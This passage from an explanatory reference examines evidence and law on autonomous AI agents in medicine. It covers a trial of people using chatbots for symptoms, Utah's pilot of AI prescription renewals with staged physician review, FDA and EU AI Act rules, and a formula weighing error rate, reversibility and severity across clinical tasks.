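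Human screening also means the system is autonomous only after a person has removed the most dangerous cases. That may be sensible, but the results are not evidence about a service that accepts anyone who opens an app.

### When members of the public use the models

EMJ's *AI Medical Assistants Fail due to User Misinterpretation* summarises the results of a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults, which tested what happens when people describe a problem to a model themselves. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios, then named the possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

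| | Models given the scenario directly | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. They often gave the model incomplete information or misunderstood its replies. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models frequently mentioned the correct condition, but participants left it out of their final answers.

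An autonomous agent would avoid part of this problem. If it books the scan or calls the ambulance itself, the patient does not have to pick the right suggestion out of a long reply. It would still depend on what the patient tells it, though newer models may be better at asking for the details they need. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, so they may have been less careful than people with real symptoms.

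Even when given the full scenario, the models alone chose the right course of action in little more than half of cases. This is also worrying, because an autonomous model would have to decide what to do about a disease, which is much harder than naming it. All three models date from 2024, however, so these percentages do not describe current systems.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot that lets an AI agent from Doctronic renew prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed prescriber has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

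Supervision in Utah's prescription renewal pilot decreases in stages. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Under the first account, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would only rule out a serious error rate above about 1.2%.

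Pharmacists remain another check. They can see that a renewal came from the agent and can refer it to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They disagreed with the other 9%, or between six and seven of every 100 requests, and without review those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy.

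That number is not a rate of harm, since a physician may only have wanted a recent blood pressure reading first. The agreement could also be too high, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged recommendations that the agent had already made. Reviewing recommendations this way led to anchoring in the NHS evaluation. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review.

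The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked Utah to stop the pilot because of possible side effects and drug interactions. The office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that physicians were still doing so, but that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. It also reported that none of the five AI specialists on the programme's oversight board was a doctor.

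### What the law allows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an autonomous diagnostic system, IDx-DR, in April 2018, before today's language models existed. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that it works without a physician reviewing the images on the spot, and that in a trial with 900 patients it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. Unusually, the manufacturer accepts contractual liability. IDx-DR looks for one disease and decides only whether to refer the patient, so its authorisation is a poor guide to what regulators would require of an agent like MIRA.

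Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. An agent that acts without a clinician cannot use this exemption because no professional reviews its recommendations. Utah's agreement relaxes state rules but does not change federal device law.

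In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to recognise automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article does not require a clinician to approve each output, so it requires less than what this reference calls supervision. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

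Neither system was designed for agents. *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules for static devices need to be replaced by oversight that adapts as the agent changes. Payment and liability are also obstacles. A review summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, expects autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030, but notes that insurers have no category for care without a clinician and that liability rules assume a supervising human. Two of the review's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

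In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 28% of organisations already had agents in production, and 72% of leaders said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The figures come from the security company Imprivata, which sells products that address this problem. Many of these agents probably do administrative work, but an agent that the IT department doesn't know about has no tested limits on what it may order.

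### Errors that someone can still undo

Law and evidence both treat autonomy as one question more often than they should. The danger of a task depends on how often the agent is wrong, whether anyone can correct the error in time, and how bad the result is if nobody does. Let *q* be the chance of an error, *d* the chance that someone notices and reverses it before it does harm, and *S* the severity of the harm. The average harm per case is

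*q* × (1 − *d*) × *S*

An error rate that is tolerable in one task could be unacceptable in another, because tasks differ in how often errors are corrected in time and how serious the harm is when they aren't. Suppose an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, both when it renews blood pressure tablets and when it decides which patients with a headache can stay at home. If a pharmacist, the patient or a check-up corrects 90% of the bad renewals in time, 0.2% of renewals do harm. If only 30% of the wrongly reassured patients come back in time, 1.4% of the headache decisions do harm, and a missed brain haemorrhage is far worse than a month on the wrong tablets.

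The table applies this reasoning to six tasks. The judgements about reversibility are general ones, and individual patients will differ.

| Task | Likely result of an error | Can someone undo it in time? | Evidence for acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a routine blood test | Cost, or a delayed diagnosis | Usually | Simulations |
| Referring a patient after a retinal scan | An unnecessary visit, or missed eye disease | Often, at the next screening | FDA authorisation since 2018, for software that is not a language model |
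| Renewing a long-term drug | Side effects, or a treatment that needed changing | Usually | Utah pilot, with doctors reviewing every renewal as of July 2026 |
| Replacing potassium through a vein | A dangerous heart rhythm | Rarely, once the drug is in the blood | Simulations, with software checks |
| Telling a patient to stay at home | A missed emergency | Only if the patient returns | Little, because studies screened out emergencies |
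| Choosing an operation | Unnecessary surgery, or none when the patient needs it | Only before surgery | Simulations, and a surgeon would still review the patient |

Waiting for a clinician can also cause harm. Utah's pilot exists partly because patients in areas with too few doctors have trouble renewing their prescriptions. A patient may run out of heart medicine while waiting for a renewal that an agent could have handled correctly. The case for letting an agent renew prescriptions is strongest for drugs that patients have taken for years without problems, because most of those renewals are routine and stopping suddenly is risky.

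It is much weaker for advice to stay at home, because that advice leaves no order for a pharmacist to question or a nurse to refuse, and the patient may be the only person who knows that the agent gave it. Even so, the advice looks like the mildest action in the table, since the agent orders nothing and touches no record.
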